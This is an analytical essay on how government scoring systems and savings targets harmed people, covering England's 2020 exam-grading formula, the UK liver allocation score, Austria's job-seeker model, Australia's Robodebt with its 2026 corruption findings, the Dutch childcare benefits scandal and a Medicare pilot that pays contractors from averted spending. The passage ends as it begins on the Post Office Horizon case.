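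Wang and colleagues' argument is weaker against some of the systems here. A tax model estimates whether a return already filed is wrong, which an auditor can check, whereas nobody can find out whether a defendant kept in jail would have reoffended. But an agency benefits from a checkable target only if it checks some people whom the model did not choose. The IRS audited about 14,000 randomly selected taxpayers a year, and those audits made it possible to see that its model was targeting the wrong kind of error. The municipalities that used the fraud scorecard could have visited a few hundred randomly chosen claimants at any time in twenty years.

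## Goals set for the whole population: exam grades, liver transplants and job support

Some government systems can fail a person while meeting their objective, because the objective concerns the whole population. In 2020 England's exam regulator wanted the national spread of grades to resemble earlier years, and the UK's transplant service aims to gain as many years of life as it can from donated livers. A pupil can get the wrong grade, or a patient can wait too long, even when the national figures match the target. By contrast, a tax model that sends an auditor to an honest filer has made a mistake by its own measure.

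### Grades by school history

In March 2020, England cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. They included GCSEs, which pupils take at 16, and A levels, which they take at 18 and which largely decide university places. The regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to give the grade each pupil would probably have achieved and to rank the pupils in each subject. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains how it used this information.

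The teachers' grades were generous. At A level, they would have raised the share of A* grades, the highest, from 7.7% to 13.9% in one year. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had generally predicted how pupils would do on a good day. Some schools were more generous than others, so accepting every grade would have penalised pupils with strict teachers. Ofqual wanted to remove that unfairness and keep national standards in line with previous years.

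It kept the teachers' rankings and, except in small classes, ignored their grades. For each school and subject, a formula predicted the share of pupils who would reach each grade:

*P* = *c* + *r*(*q* − *p*)

- *P* is the predicted share of this year's pupils who get a particular grade or better.
- *c* is the share of the school's pupils who did so in recent years (three years for A levels).
- *q* is the share that national patterns predict for this year's pupils, given their results in earlier exams.
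- *p* is the same prediction for the school's past pupils.
- *r* is the share of pupils whose earlier results are on record, for this year's class or for past classes, whichever is lower.

The formula starts from the school's past results, and *q* − *p* adjusts them if this year's class is stronger or weaker than usual. In Ofqual's example, 42.7% of a school's past pupils had achieved a B or better. This year's class had better GCSE results, so *q* was 43.7% and *p* was 38.3%, and *r* was 0.89. The formula gives 42.7 + 0.89 × 5.4, or 47.5%. The class has 35 pupils, so the top 17 in the teachers' ranking get at least a B. The pupil ranked last gets a U, which is a fail, even if the teacher expected the whole class to pass.

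Suppose a school enters 25 pupils for a subject in which none of its 75 recent pupils got an A*. This year's class resembles earlier ones, except that a pupil in the fifth tenth nationally has been replaced by a girl whose GCSE results put her in the top tenth. In Ofqual's example figures, 36.1% of pupils in the top tenth get an A*, compared with 0.5% of those in the fifth. This change therefore raises the expected number of A* grades by 0.356. Divided among 25 pupils, that makes *P* about 1.4%, which rounds to no A* grades.

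She gets an A at best, however certain her teachers are. A larger class would not help her, because she would still add only about a third of an A* to the school's total. If the school had two such pupils, the total would round up to one, and the A* would go to whichever of them the teachers ranked first. If a hundred schools each had one such pupil, about 36 of those pupils would have earned an A* in the exam, but this step would give it to none of them. A final step adjusted grade boundaries nationally to match the overall prediction for each subject, which could raise the grades of some pupils just below a boundary.

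Ofqual knew about this risk. A week before the A-level results, its *Fairness in awarding* (2020) listed being a very able pupil at a school with weaker past results as a possible ground for appeal. But only schools could appeal, and pupils could not challenge their teachers' judgement.

When Ofqual tested the model on 2019 results, the model predicted more than 90% of pupils' grades to within one grade in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. But a one-grade error can lose a pupil a university place, and the test assumed that teachers would rank their pupils correctly. In GCSE English language, schools' actual results changed more between 2018 and 2019 than the model predicted. Ofqual took this as a sign that the method would not widen gaps between social groups, but it also means that the model understated how much schools could improve.

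### The exemption for small classes

No statistical model can say much about a class of four, so Ofqual relied on teachers' grades where numbers were small. It measured size by the harmonic mean of this year's entry, *a*, and the school's total entry in the years of past data, *b*:

*n* = 2*ab* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

If *n* was below 5, the teachers' grades stood. If it was above 15, the formula alone decided the spread of grades. For values in between, Ofqual used a mixture of the two. For a school with steady numbers and three years of data, *n* is 1.5 times the class size, so a class of three kept its teachers' grades, a class of eight got a mixture with 30% of the weight on the teachers' grades, and a class of ten had its spread of grades decided by the formula alone.

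Teachers graded generously, so the exemption for small classes was an advantage. Ofqual could have offset it by lowering grades in larger classes to keep the national total at the intended level. It decided against this because pupils in those classes would have received lower grades because of other schools' leniency. Instead, it let the share of A-level grades at A or above rise by 2.4 percentage points. Small classes are common in subjects such as Latin, German and Russian, and in independent (fee-paying) schools. The share of top grades rose by 4.7 points at independent schools and by only 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges.

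On 13 August, A-level pupils learned that the process had lowered about 39% of the grades their teachers had submitted. Most of these fell by one grade, but 3.6% of all final grades differed from the teacher's by two or more. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) gives a more mixed picture than the common claim that the formula marked down poor pupils in particular. Adjustments were similar across socio-economic groups overall, but larger for better-off pupils at A and A* and for poorer pupils at lower grades. The formula most clearly disadvantaged pupils who were much better than their school's past results, or whose classes were too big for the exemption.

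The process "did not command public confidence", according to *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020*, and the government abandoned it four days after the A-level results. Pupils then received the higher of their teacher's grade and the calculated one (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020). This helped the girl at the invented school, but it meant the government no longer held national results steady, and pupils with strict teachers were again worse off than pupils with generous ones.

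### Years of life, up to five

The UK has used a formula to offer donated livers to adults since 2018. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives two aims, to gain more years of life from the livers and to reduce deaths on the waiting list. When a liver becomes available, a computer calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for each suitable patient:

score = expected days alive in the next five years with this liver − expected days alive in the next five years without a transplant

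Patients with higher scores come first. The score estimates how much a patient would gain from treatment, which is much closer to what doctors want to know than what the cost model in American hospitals estimates. The five-year limit causes the problem, as two invented patients show.

| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 65 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survival without a transplant | 2 years | 6 months |
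| Survival with a transplant | 35 years | 12 years |
| Gain over a lifetime | 33 years | 11.5 years |
| Gain within five years | 3 years | 4.5 years |

The score counts 39% of the older patient's gain but only 9% of the younger patient's, so the older patient gets the liver, although the younger one would gain nearly three times as many years. The real score averages over the chances of dying at each point, but the limit has the same effect.

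With a ten-year limit, the older patient would still rank first, by 9.5 years to 8. The younger one would move ahead only if the limit exceeded 13.5 years. To predict survival that far ahead, statisticians would have to rely on data from people who had their transplants long ago, when treatment was different. A short limit makes the prediction more reliable but leaves out most of what a young patient could gain.

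Modelling based on 1,808 patients from Scotland's liver transplant unit found the same pattern. The median score was 1,317 days for patients aged 60 or over and 706 days for those aged 25 to 49. Predicted survival with a transplant was almost the same in both groups, at 1,599 and 1,573 days, because it is capped at five years (about 1,826 days). Nearly all the difference came from predicted survival without a transplant, which was 263 days for the older group and 861 for the younger. The score therefore came close to ranking these patients by how soon they were predicted to die without a transplant.

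There is a good argument for doing that, because both patients survive if the older one gets this liver and the younger one lives long enough to get the next. But the argument relies on the prediction that younger patients can wait, and the age groups did not differ in severity on three standard measures of liver disease. Many younger patients would have had to become urgently ill before their score was likely to bring an offer, while some older patients could reach such a score when their disease was still too mild to qualify for a transplant. Short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data may have made the predictions less accurate.

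*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* reports that deaths on the waiting list fell in the scheme's first two years and that survival after transplant did not worsen. Death rates on the list also became more equal across age groups. These results are evidence that the scheme met its second aim, but they do not establish that it met its first, because a count that stops at five years is a poor proxy for years of life gained.

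### A review of the liver scheme

Patient groups have objected to the weight given to age and to the scheme's complexity. In a joint response to a five-year review of the scheme, several charities asked for independent experts to check the calculation and for the transplant service to publish it in a form that patients could understand (PSC Support, *NLOS Review*, 2025). Primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC) is a disease of the bile ducts, typically diagnosed in people in their twenties or thirties, and a transplant is the only treatment that can save their lives. Patients with PSC commonly report longer waits than other patients.

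NHS Blood and Transplant's review considered whether the scheme should continue or change. According to *NLOS*, the September 2025 response by the charity PSC Support, the review's draft report accepted much of the criticism. The draft linked PSC patients' disadvantage to how the scheme weights age and recommended that the new version not use age as an unadjusted variable. It also proposed a score based on need, with measures of quality of life, and a way for patients to appeal. A score based on need would change the scheme's objective, which until now has been the gain from a transplant.

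The existing scheme does not cover livers from donors who died after their hearts stopped, so hospitals can choose who receives them. PSC Support calls this a "lifeline" for some patients because doctors can use it to make up for the score's shortcomings. The charity wants hospitals to keep that discretion until the new scheme has proved fair. It also complains that the service has left some agreed changes undone for more than five years.

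The review had finished by December 2025, when Derek Manas, the service's medical director for transplantation, announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* (2025) that the work was moving to implementation. Statisticians had updated the estimates behind the score in 2022, but the allocation policy that took effect in October 2025 still used the 2018 scheme.

### Austria's three groups of job seekers

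Austria's public employment service, the AMS, planned to use predictions to decide how much help to give people looking for work. Its model, which it made public in 2018, sorted them into three groups:

- The top group had at least a 66% chance of getting three months' work within seven months.
- The bottom group had less than a 25% chance of getting six months' work within two years.
- Everyone else was in the middle group.

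The service meant to concentrate its more expensive help, such as training courses, on the middle group. It reasoned that people in the top group would find work anyway, while those in the bottom group probably would not, even with a course. The bottom group would get cheaper support instead.

The model added up weights for each person's characteristics and converted the total into a probability of work. In one published version, being a woman had a weight of −0.14, and caring for someone had a weight of −0.15 that applied only to women. If the model gave a man a 70% chance of work, it would give a woman with the same record a 67% chance, or 64% if she also had caring duties.

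A lower score could help or hurt a woman, depending on which group it put her in. Falling from 70% to 64% would move her from the top group to the middle one, where she could get more help. But if similar weights applied to the long-term prediction, a man with a 28% chance of employment would be in the middle group, while a comparable woman with caring duties would have a 23% chance and be in the bottom one. The state would then spend less on training mothers because employers were reluctant to hire them.

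The weights may have described the labour market accurately, but a person's chance of finding work doesn't show how much a course would improve that chance. Someone at 20% might rise to 40% with training, while someone at 50% might rise only to 55%. The liver score at least compares each patient's prospects with and without treatment. The Austrian model predicted only whether someone would find work, and the service assumed that people with middling chances would benefit most.

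The data protection authority banned the model in August 2020, effective January 2021, because it lacked a legal basis. The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban in December 2020, but the planned national launch did not go ahead. In December 2023 the Supreme Administrative Court set aside the lower court's ruling and sent the case back. How far counsellors would rely on the score in practice was an important question, because European law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing.

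### More places or better predictions

An employment service could instead try to find the people with the worst prospects and help them first. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, study whether an agency with this aim should improve its predictions or examine more people. Suppose that a share *β* of the population is in serious need and the agency can examine a share *α*. Prediction quality is *R*², the proportion of the variation in outcomes that the model explains, from 0 to 1. The measure of success, *V*, is the share of people in need whom the agency examines. They then calculate a "prediction-access ratio":

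ratio = (increase in *V* from a small increase in *α*) ÷ (increase in *V* from an equal increase in *R*²)

When the ratio is above 1, more capacity does more good than an equal improvement in prediction. The model assumes that outcomes and errors follow a bell curve. It gives a ratio of at least 1 when *R*² is between 0.15 and 0.85, between 3% and 50% of people are in need, and the agency can examine no more people than are in need. The paper calls better prediction a "first and last-mile effort" because it matters most when the agency can predict almost nothing, or when it predicts almost perfectly and has just enough capacity for everyone in need.

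Adding capacity may not cost the same as an equal step in prediction, so an agency cannot set its budget from the ratio alone. It should add capacity if doing so costs less than the ratio multiplied by the cost of the step in prediction.

The researchers tested the theory on German records of 274,515 job seekers. Their model explained 15% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, which is typical for such predictions. About 15% of unemployment spells lasted more than a year, the legal definition of long-term unemployment. For 1,000 new job seekers, 150 of whom would become long-term unemployed, the results imply roughly the following:

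| People examined | Future long-term unemployed found | Missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 42 | 108 |
| 250 | 84 | 66 |
| 400 | 113 | 37 |

An agency with exactly 150 places would miss most of the people it was looking for. A simple decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper did nearly as well as the complex model, with *V* only 1% to 8% lower, so the agency could use the tree and spend the savings on more counsellors.

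These results depend on the assumption that examining someone who turns out not to need help does no harm. That is reasonable for an interview about training but clearly wrong for a fraud investigation. *V* also counts each person the agency finds as a success, whether or not its help works.

### What ranking does when places are few

*The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares two ways of allocating a fixed number of places. Under strict ranking, everyone in the first category gets a place before anyone in the second. Under weighting, each category gets a set share of the places. If there are *B* places and a category of *n* people gets a share *w*, each person in it has a *wB* ÷ *n* chance of a place, up to a maximum of 1.

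Suppose a city has 50 homes for 100 families and 900 single adults who need housing. If families rank first, each family has a 50% chance of getting a home and single adults have none. If families instead have 70% of the weight, 35 families and 15 single adults get homes, which gives each single adult a 1.7% chance. When families rank first and there are enough homes to house some single adults too, each additional family takes a home from a single adult, whereas under fixed weights it lowers only other families' chances.

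Moon and Guha focus on groups that are not part of the ranking criteria. They used shelter records from a large North American city, where refugees were more likely than others to belong to families. With housing for 5% of the shelter population, ranking families first gave refugees a 5.5% chance of a home and everyone else 4.4%. The gap is about one percentage point, but it means refugees were 26% more likely to be housed. Weighting families at 70% reduced this relative gap to 13%.

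In the model, ranking can make such relative gaps extremely large as places run out. This is partly arithmetic, because dividing by a number close to zero gives a large result however few people are involved. A gap can also be justified if the favoured group really is in greater danger. A drawback of weighting is that it gives some places to people whom the city considers less vulnerable. The model covers only one round of allocation and leaves places unused when a category's share exceeds the number of people in it, which a real agency would avoid.

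Moon and Guha do not reject ranking. A lottery would apply the same procedure to everyone, but they accept that it may be ethically or politically unacceptable when some people's needs are far more acute.

### When scarcity forces a choice

The best defence of a population-wide objective is that somebody will go without, whatever the agency does. If 20 patients need a liver and only one is available, a surgeon working without a formula still has to choose between them. The surgeon's criteria may be worse than the score's. Researchers also ran 1,808 patients through the score to measure its effect on the young, which they could not do with a surgeon's criteria.

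The defence is strong for livers, because there is a physical shortage and fewer people died on the waiting list in the scheme's first two years. It is weaker for the exam formula, because giving one pupil an A* doesn't use up anything another pupil needs. University places were limited, and employers and universities had reason to want grades that meant the same as in other years. But the limit on A* grades at the invented school came from Ofqual's method, and Ofqual had already let the national total rise to protect pupils in larger classes.

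Job support lies between the two. Counsellors and courses cost money, so a service cannot offer everything to everyone, but a government can decide to pay for more of them. The German results suggest that expanding support would often reach more people in need than an equal improvement in prediction. Officials cannot learn this from a model that only ranks job seekers, because the number of places is fixed outside the model.

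## How the goals were chosen and why objections did not change them

Ranking job seekers with a model cannot show that there are too few places, because a budget sets the number of places. Robodebt also began with a budget figure. Officials at the Department of Human Services (DHS) promised savings that only income averaging could deliver, so anyone who objected to averaging was also objecting to the savings.

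Ministers had made clear what kind of proposal they would welcome. The Liberal-National Coalition came to power in September 2013 with budget control and debt reduction second on its list of priorities. In July 2014 the social services minister, Kevin Andrews, proposed a committee on recovering more of the debts people owed the government. His successor, Scott Morrison, later prime minister, told an interviewer in January 2015 that he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". But no minister appears to have asked for averaging. DHS employees came up with Robodebt, according to the Royal Commission's overview, which barnoldlaw reproduces.

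### A savings figure that only averaging could reach

In February 2015 DHS sent Morrison and the human services minister, Marise Payne, a briefing called an Executive Minute. It proposed reviewing the 866,857 discrepancies between tax and welfare records and estimated that this would save A$1.2 billion. The version sent to Cabinet a month later put the gross savings at A$1.1 billion, or about A$1,270 per discrepancy. The May budget forecast that the reviews and some smaller measures would together save A$1.7 billion over five years.

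The forecast seems to have assumed that so many discrepancies must mean a great deal of debt. But a student who works only while off benefit produces a large discrepancy and owes nothing. Experienced compliance officers had also already checked the most suspicious files from those years and passed over the rest. The Royal Commission thought they had probably recovered most of the money.

According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, DHS could carry out fewer than 30,000 manual investigations a year. At that rate, 866,857 cases would have taken about 29 years, and the plan allowed three. The cost estimates assumed that software would average the income of everyone who failed to respond, and nobody proposed hiring ten times as many officers instead.

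The savings fell far short of the forecast. The Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra* quotes the Royal Commission's estimate that the scheme cost A$971 million in total and A$565 million net, which implies savings of about A$406 million. The total includes the cost of suspending and winding back the scheme, so Robodebt would have looked cheaper if nobody had stopped it. Even before the suspension, though, the online system worked so badly that DHS had to take on large numbers of temporary staff to answer enquiries, and officials had overestimated both the number of debts and their average size.

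### How averaging disappeared from the Cabinet paper

DHS ran the payments, but the Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for the policy and the law behind them. DHS described its idea to DSS in October 2014, and DSS consulted its own lawyers. They replied in November that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required officials to look at what a person actually earned each fortnight. DSS's policy staff added that the resulting debts could be wrong.

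The Royal Commission found no evidence that DSS passed this advice on at the time, according to LSJ, an Australian law journal. But DSS repeatedly told DHS in January and February 2015 that the scheme would need new legislation, and the Executive Minute included the warning. Morrison signed the minute on 20 February, agreeing that the two departments should work on the necessary changes to the law.

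Those changes would have been hard to pass. Parliament would have had to alter the entitlement rules for payments people had received years earlier. Senior officials generally understood that a measure was less likely to go ahead if it needed legislation, because the government depended on minor parties and independents in the Senate.

On 26 February Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at DSS, told DHS that her department's "bottom line" was that officials could not change how they calculated income without legislation. The next day Mark Withnell, the DHS manager responsible for the proposal, told two DSS officials that the scheme would not use averaging. By 3 March the draft Cabinet paper no longer mentioned a need for legislation. It did not mention averaging either, and it stated that DHS would not change how it assessed income.

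The number of reviews had not changed, however, and the expected savings had fallen by less than a tenth. If DHS had given up averaging, most of the savings should have disappeared. The Royal Commission considered it "not credible" that anyone closely involved could have believed the proposal had fundamentally changed. The Cabinet committee that approved the paper on 25 March had less chance of noticing that it had not, because it received the paper as one of 51 social services proposals for that year's budget.

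A trial in mid-2015 gave officials another chance to reconsider. A draft briefing of 2 July recorded that 60% of people had not responded and that DHS was raising debts against them from tax records. Malisa Golightly, the senior official above Withnell, decided not to send the briefing to the head of the department. According to Self Employed Australia's extracts from the Royal Commission's report, decision-makers then judged the scheme by the number of reviews completed and the savings achieved. By those measures, a debt raised because a letter had gone to an old address counted the same as one confirmed by payslips. Through 2016, the minister received reports of unprecedented success that did not mention staff concerns.

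### What happened to the Ombudsman's inquiry

The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, wrote to Alan Tudge, the human services minister, in December 2016 to explain why averaging produced wrong debts. The following month a Centrelink worker told a journalist the same thing. Tudge dictated a reply less than 15 minutes after hearing of the worker's account, and none of his comments dealt with incorrect debts.

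The Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an inquiry in January 2017 that could have ended the scheme. DSS obtained a new opinion from one of its lawyers, who wrote that DHS could rely on averaged income "as a last resort" if the person had been given a chance to supply better information. The opinion cited no legislation or case. DSS gave the opinion to the Ombudsman but at first withheld the 2014 advice.

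When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, DSS handed that over too. To explain the contradiction, DSS claimed that DHS had since changed the process so that people could correct the tax figures. This was false, because the original plan had also allowed corrections. Such a change would not have solved the legal problem anyway, because an annual figure is not evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight, even if they are given a chance to reply.

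The Ombudsman decided not to publicly question whether averaging was lawful. DHS staff contributed a good deal to his April 2017 report, which criticised the online system but concluded that its rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers and officials cited the report for the next two years as proof that the scheme was sound. The Royal Commission blamed deception by both departments, but also found weaknesses in the Ombudsman's own processes. The Ombudsman raised the legal question again in 2018, but DHS persuaded him to leave it out of his next report.

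### Losing cases without changing the rule

People could also challenge their debts before the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions. They needed some confidence to do so, because the debt notices did not explain the calculation. In 2016 and 2017, several tribunal members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. One of them explicitly found the method unlawful on 8 March 2017, a month before the Ombudsman published his report.

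DHS disagreed with these rulings and could have appealed to a higher level of the tribunal. Under its arrangements with DSS, it should have referred the rulings to DSS so that the two departments could consider an appeal. Instead, it recalculated the debt of the person who had won and went on averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish first-level decisions, so the next person with the same argument usually could not know that it had already succeeded.

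By obeying a ruling, DHS gave up one debt, but an appeal could have led to a published decision against the whole scheme. A department that wanted to know whether averaging was lawful would have appealed. The Royal Commission used the words "The cover-up continued" to introduce its account of these events.

In 2018 a tribunal member relied on an article by Terry Carney, a law professor and former member of the tribunal, and DSS finally asked outside solicitors for advice. In August the solicitors advised in a draft that the law did not permit DHS to determine someone's entitlement by averaging income data from the tax office. DSS never had the draft finalised and did not act on it.

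In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, a senior legal adviser to the government, gave the advice that ended averaging. He concluded that averaged income could not establish a debt without other evidence that the person's income was steady over exactly the period the employer had reported. DSS's lawyers had made much the same point almost five years earlier. By 2019, though, the government also had to defend the *Amato* case in the Federal Court.

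### The corruption findings of 2026

In July 2023 the Royal Commission referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. Its explanation, recorded in Robertson's *Report to the Inspector of National Anti-Corruption Commission* (2025), was essentially that an investigation would not add value in the public interest. The decision drew 1,164 complaints, according to *Chapter 2* of a Parliament of Australia committee report. The inspector who oversees the commission found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. Geoffrey Nettle, a retired High Court judge, then reconsidered the referrals and decided in February 2025 that all six warranted investigation.

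A deputy commissioner heard the six and 33 other witnesses in private. Her report, published in March 2026, found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

| Person and role at the time | What the Royal Commission had alleged | Finding in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mark Withnell, DHS general manager | Helped to word a Cabinet paper that hid averaging | Serious corrupt conduct: intentionally misled DSS officials in 2015 |
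| Serena Wilson, DSS deputy secretary | Misled the Ombudsman | Serious corrupt conduct: intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017 |
| Catherine Halbert, senior DSS official | Misled the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
| Annette Musolino, DHS chief counsel | Held back legal advice in 2017 and overstated the case for averaging in 2018 | No corrupt conduct |
| Kathryn Campbell, DHS secretary | Took part in misleading a Cabinet committee and kept the legal problem from the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
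| Scott Morrison, social services minister | May have known the Cabinet paper was misleading, or avoided asking | No corrupt conduct |

The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer anyone to prosecutors. It concluded that there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence by Withnell or Wilson beyond reasonable doubt. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains why admissible evidence can be lacking even when someone has made admissions. An anti-corruption body can force witnesses to answer questions, but a criminal court cannot use those answers against them.

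Withnell told the Royal Commission that he thought DHS had abandoned averaging, and later told the anti-corruption investigation that he expected officers to use it only after a full inquiry. The deputy commissioner rejected both accounts, partly because Withnell knew how few cases the department could investigate by hand and knew that it could not achieve the savings without automatic averaging.

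The deputy commissioner was less sure that Withnell had meant to mislead Cabinet about the need for legislation. Two of his colleagues believed that averaging the income of someone who had not replied was no different from the old practice of averaging after an investigation had failed to find better evidence. Few people in the division knew the relevant law, and staff mostly relied on what they thought DHS had always done. She found it reasonably possible that Withnell had come to share his colleagues' view by late February 2015.

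She thought he had most likely acted because Golightly's demands had worn him down. Witnesses described Golightly as a manager who bullied her staff and whom few dared to contradict. Golightly had died before either inquiry began and could not give her side. The deputy commissioner suspected at times that Golightly had told Withnell to deceive DSS, but decided that he had more likely acted alone.

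The two inquiries disagreed about whether Morrison could rely on the advice he was given. The Royal Commission wrote that he "was not entitled without further question" to rely on a paper that reversed the earlier legal position, according to the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten Question Time transcript*. He had signed a document five weeks earlier that said the scheme needed new legislation. The anti-corruption investigation found that he was entitled to rely on his departments' advice, according to Monash Lens. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, welcomed this as clearing him of misleading Cabinet. A minister can fail to ask an obvious question without being corrupt, so the Royal Commission's criticism is compatible with the finding that he was not corrupt, but it does conflict with the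 finding that he could rely on the advice.

Among the critics of how the investigation was run, Begley (2026), in *Running interference for the DPP. Has the NACC redefined its role?*, argues that the hearings should have been public and that the deputy commissioner demanded too much proof. His main evidence is a passage that favours a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as the explanation. He presents it as her reasoning, but it comes from Justice Bernard Murphy's 2021 judgment approving the first class-action settlement, written before the Royal Commission had uncovered most of the evidence.

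A court has since taken a much harsher view than Murphy did. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) approved the second settlement in June and wrote that the scheme's authors and promoters had acted in "contumelious disregard of individual rights". He added that the scheme's unlawfulness was certainly clear by 2017, if not in March 2015. The settlement covers a new claim of misfeasance in public office, which means knowingly or recklessly misusing public power. Because the government settled, no trial tested that claim against any individual.

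### The Dutch fraud panic

Dutch policy hardened in response to a much smaller fraud. In April 2013 the broadcaster RTL Nieuws reported that gangs were bringing Bulgarians to the Netherlands to register an address, claim benefits in advance and go home. The scheme had cost a few million euros. Members of parliament were furious with Frans Weekers, the state secretary responsible, who survived a vote of no confidence. The cabinet set up a ministerial committee on fraud under the prime minister, Mark Rutte.

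The benefits department, Toeslagen, then stepped up its fraud work, on condition that the money recovered would cover the cost. Suppose a check costs €500 in staff time and finds that a family cannot prove €300 of its childcare costs. If the department reclaims €240, the proportional amount in the earlier example, it loses €260 on the check. If it reclaims the whole €10,000 benefit under the all-or-nothing rule, it gains €9,500. A team that has to cover its own costs will therefore do better financially by looking for small gaps in families' paperwork than by pursuing gangs whose money has already left the country.

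Amnesty International's analysis of the scandal also criticised this incentive to reclaim as much as possible. The incentive was not the only cause, since Toeslagen had applied the all-or-nothing rule before 2013, but money reclaimed under the rule now helped to fund the people enforcing it.

In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a senior legal adviser at Toeslagen, wrote in a memo that the department had acted reprehensibly towards parents in one of its group investigations and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and the memo came to light only during the parliamentary inquiry of 2020. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman also recommended compensation for the families in that case, but the department continued to fight many of those families.

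*Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), the parliamentary inquiry's report of December 2020, found that officials had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it also blamed ministers, parliament and the courts. Parliament had demanded tougher action on fraud and had passed a benefits law without a general hardship clause, which would have let officials reduce plainly unfair repayments. *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), the February 2024 report of a second, broader inquiry, covered fraud policy across the welfare system over several decades and warned that a similar scandal could happen again.

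### Judges who upheld the rule

Australian tribunals ruled against averaging, but DHS ignored their rulings. In the Netherlands, the highest administrative court, a division of the Council of State, sided with the government for years, reading the law as requiring Toeslagen to reclaim the full amount whatever the circumstances. Some lower-court judges, notably in Rotterdam, tried to limit repayments, but the Council of State overturned their rulings on appeal.

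In October 2019 the court changed its position without waiting for parliament to amend the law. It ruled that Toeslagen could award benefit in proportion to the costs a parent had paid and could weigh the consequences before demanding money back. The wording had therefore allowed a fairer reading, which weakens the defence that parliament had written a strict law and that unelected judges should not soften it because they dislike the results. In a 2021 review of its own decisions, the court acknowledged that it should have changed course earlier.

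The early rulings did more damage than one official's bad decision could, because every parent's lawyer could see from them that an appeal was hopeless. Toeslagen could also cite them as a respectable answer to internal critics. Judges who hear one case at a time see a parent who has not met a condition, and it may take many cases before anyone notices that thousands of families are losing everything over small sums.

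Courts in Norway failed in a similar way. Bouwmeester compares the Dutch scandal with one there, in which the welfare agency wrongly demanded at least 2,400 repayments under national rules that conflicted with European law, and judges convicted 80 people of fraud. He also cites the political scientists Mark Bovens and Paul 't Hart, who attribute the biggest policy fiascos to "the closing up of policy-making processes", such as concentrating authority among a few people and shutting out dissent.

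Stronger checks would not fully solve the problem, because officials may go around them. Bouwmeester cites other research finding that too many bodies with a veto can make policy disasters more likely. The Australian Senate was an obstacle to averaging, and this seems to have been one reason DHS wanted a version of the scheme that would never reach the Senate.

### Paying contractors from what they save

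A government can also give a private company a savings goal through its contract. In January 2026 Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and some disabled people, began a six-year pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model. In Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, technology companies use AI and other tools to check whether certain treatments, including nerve stimulators, skin substitutes and knee arthroscopy for arthritis, meet Medicare's rules. Under the published terms, each company earns a share of the spending it prevents.

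Suppose the company's share is 15%. Refusing a $20,000 treatment earns it $3,000, and approving the treatment earns it nothing. A wrong refusal earns the company as much as a right one unless someone reverses it or the contract penalises it.

The pilot has safeguards that Robodebt lacked. Only a licensed clinician can refuse a request, and Medicare adjusts the companies' pay for quality, including how well they handle requests. Medicare also has real waste to find. Its annual spending on skin substitutes outside hospital stays rose from about $250 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2024, an increase that no change in patients' wounds could explain. Still, the pilot shares some features with the Australian and Dutch schemes.

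| Step | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefit | Medicare pilot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Money sets the goal | A$1.1 billion forecast before any trial | Fraud work must cover its own costs | Contractor's income rises with spending averted |
| Errors are left out of the count | Success means reviews and savings | A reclaim over a missing paper counts in full | Partly counted, through quality adjustments and reversals |
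| The citizen has to supply the proof | Payslips up to five years old | Every childcare cost | The doctor's records must justify the treatment |
| Complaints go one by one | Tribunal wins change one debt | Courts apply the same rule to each parent | Doctors resubmit or appeal each refusal |

The last two steps are normal in any public programme. A doctor who wants Medicare to pay for an operation should be able to show that the patient needs it, and most appeals concern one person. They become dangerous when combined with the first two. If an agency profits from unanswered letters, every extra document it demands brings in money, and handling complaints one at a time hides the total number of errors.

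Medicare has tried to correct the incentive before. Its recovery audit contractors, which look for mistakes in bills that Medicare has already paid, earn a percentage of the underpayments and overpayments they find. They have to return the fee if the hospital or doctor wins an appeal. Even so, hospitals appealed so often that the audits helped create a backlog of hundreds of thousands of cases, and in 2014 Medicare offered to settle many of them for 68% of the disputed amount.

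Returning the fee also works only when somebody appeals. A hospital with a legal department can contest hundreds of refusals, and it has already treated the patient. In the new pilot, the refusal can come before the operation, and a patient in pain may give up and then look the same in the accounts as one who never needed the operation.

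## How much of the harm came from the goal

Savings targets were behind the Australian and Dutch schemes, but some government computer systems have done serious harm even though their goals were sensible. The Post Office, which the British government owns, wanted accurate accounts from its branches. Its Horizon system reported shortfalls that did not exist, and people who ran branches went to prison. Other explanations for public-sector failures include models that learn the wrong thing, bad laws, and offices that do not coordinate.

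### Faulty software

Fujitsu built Horizon, which the Post Office introduced in 1999. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, had to use it for their accounts. When Horizon showed a shortfall in cash or stock, the Post Office demanded the difference and often prosecuted the subpostmaster for theft or false accounting. Prosecutors, most often the Post Office itself, secured more than 900 convictions.

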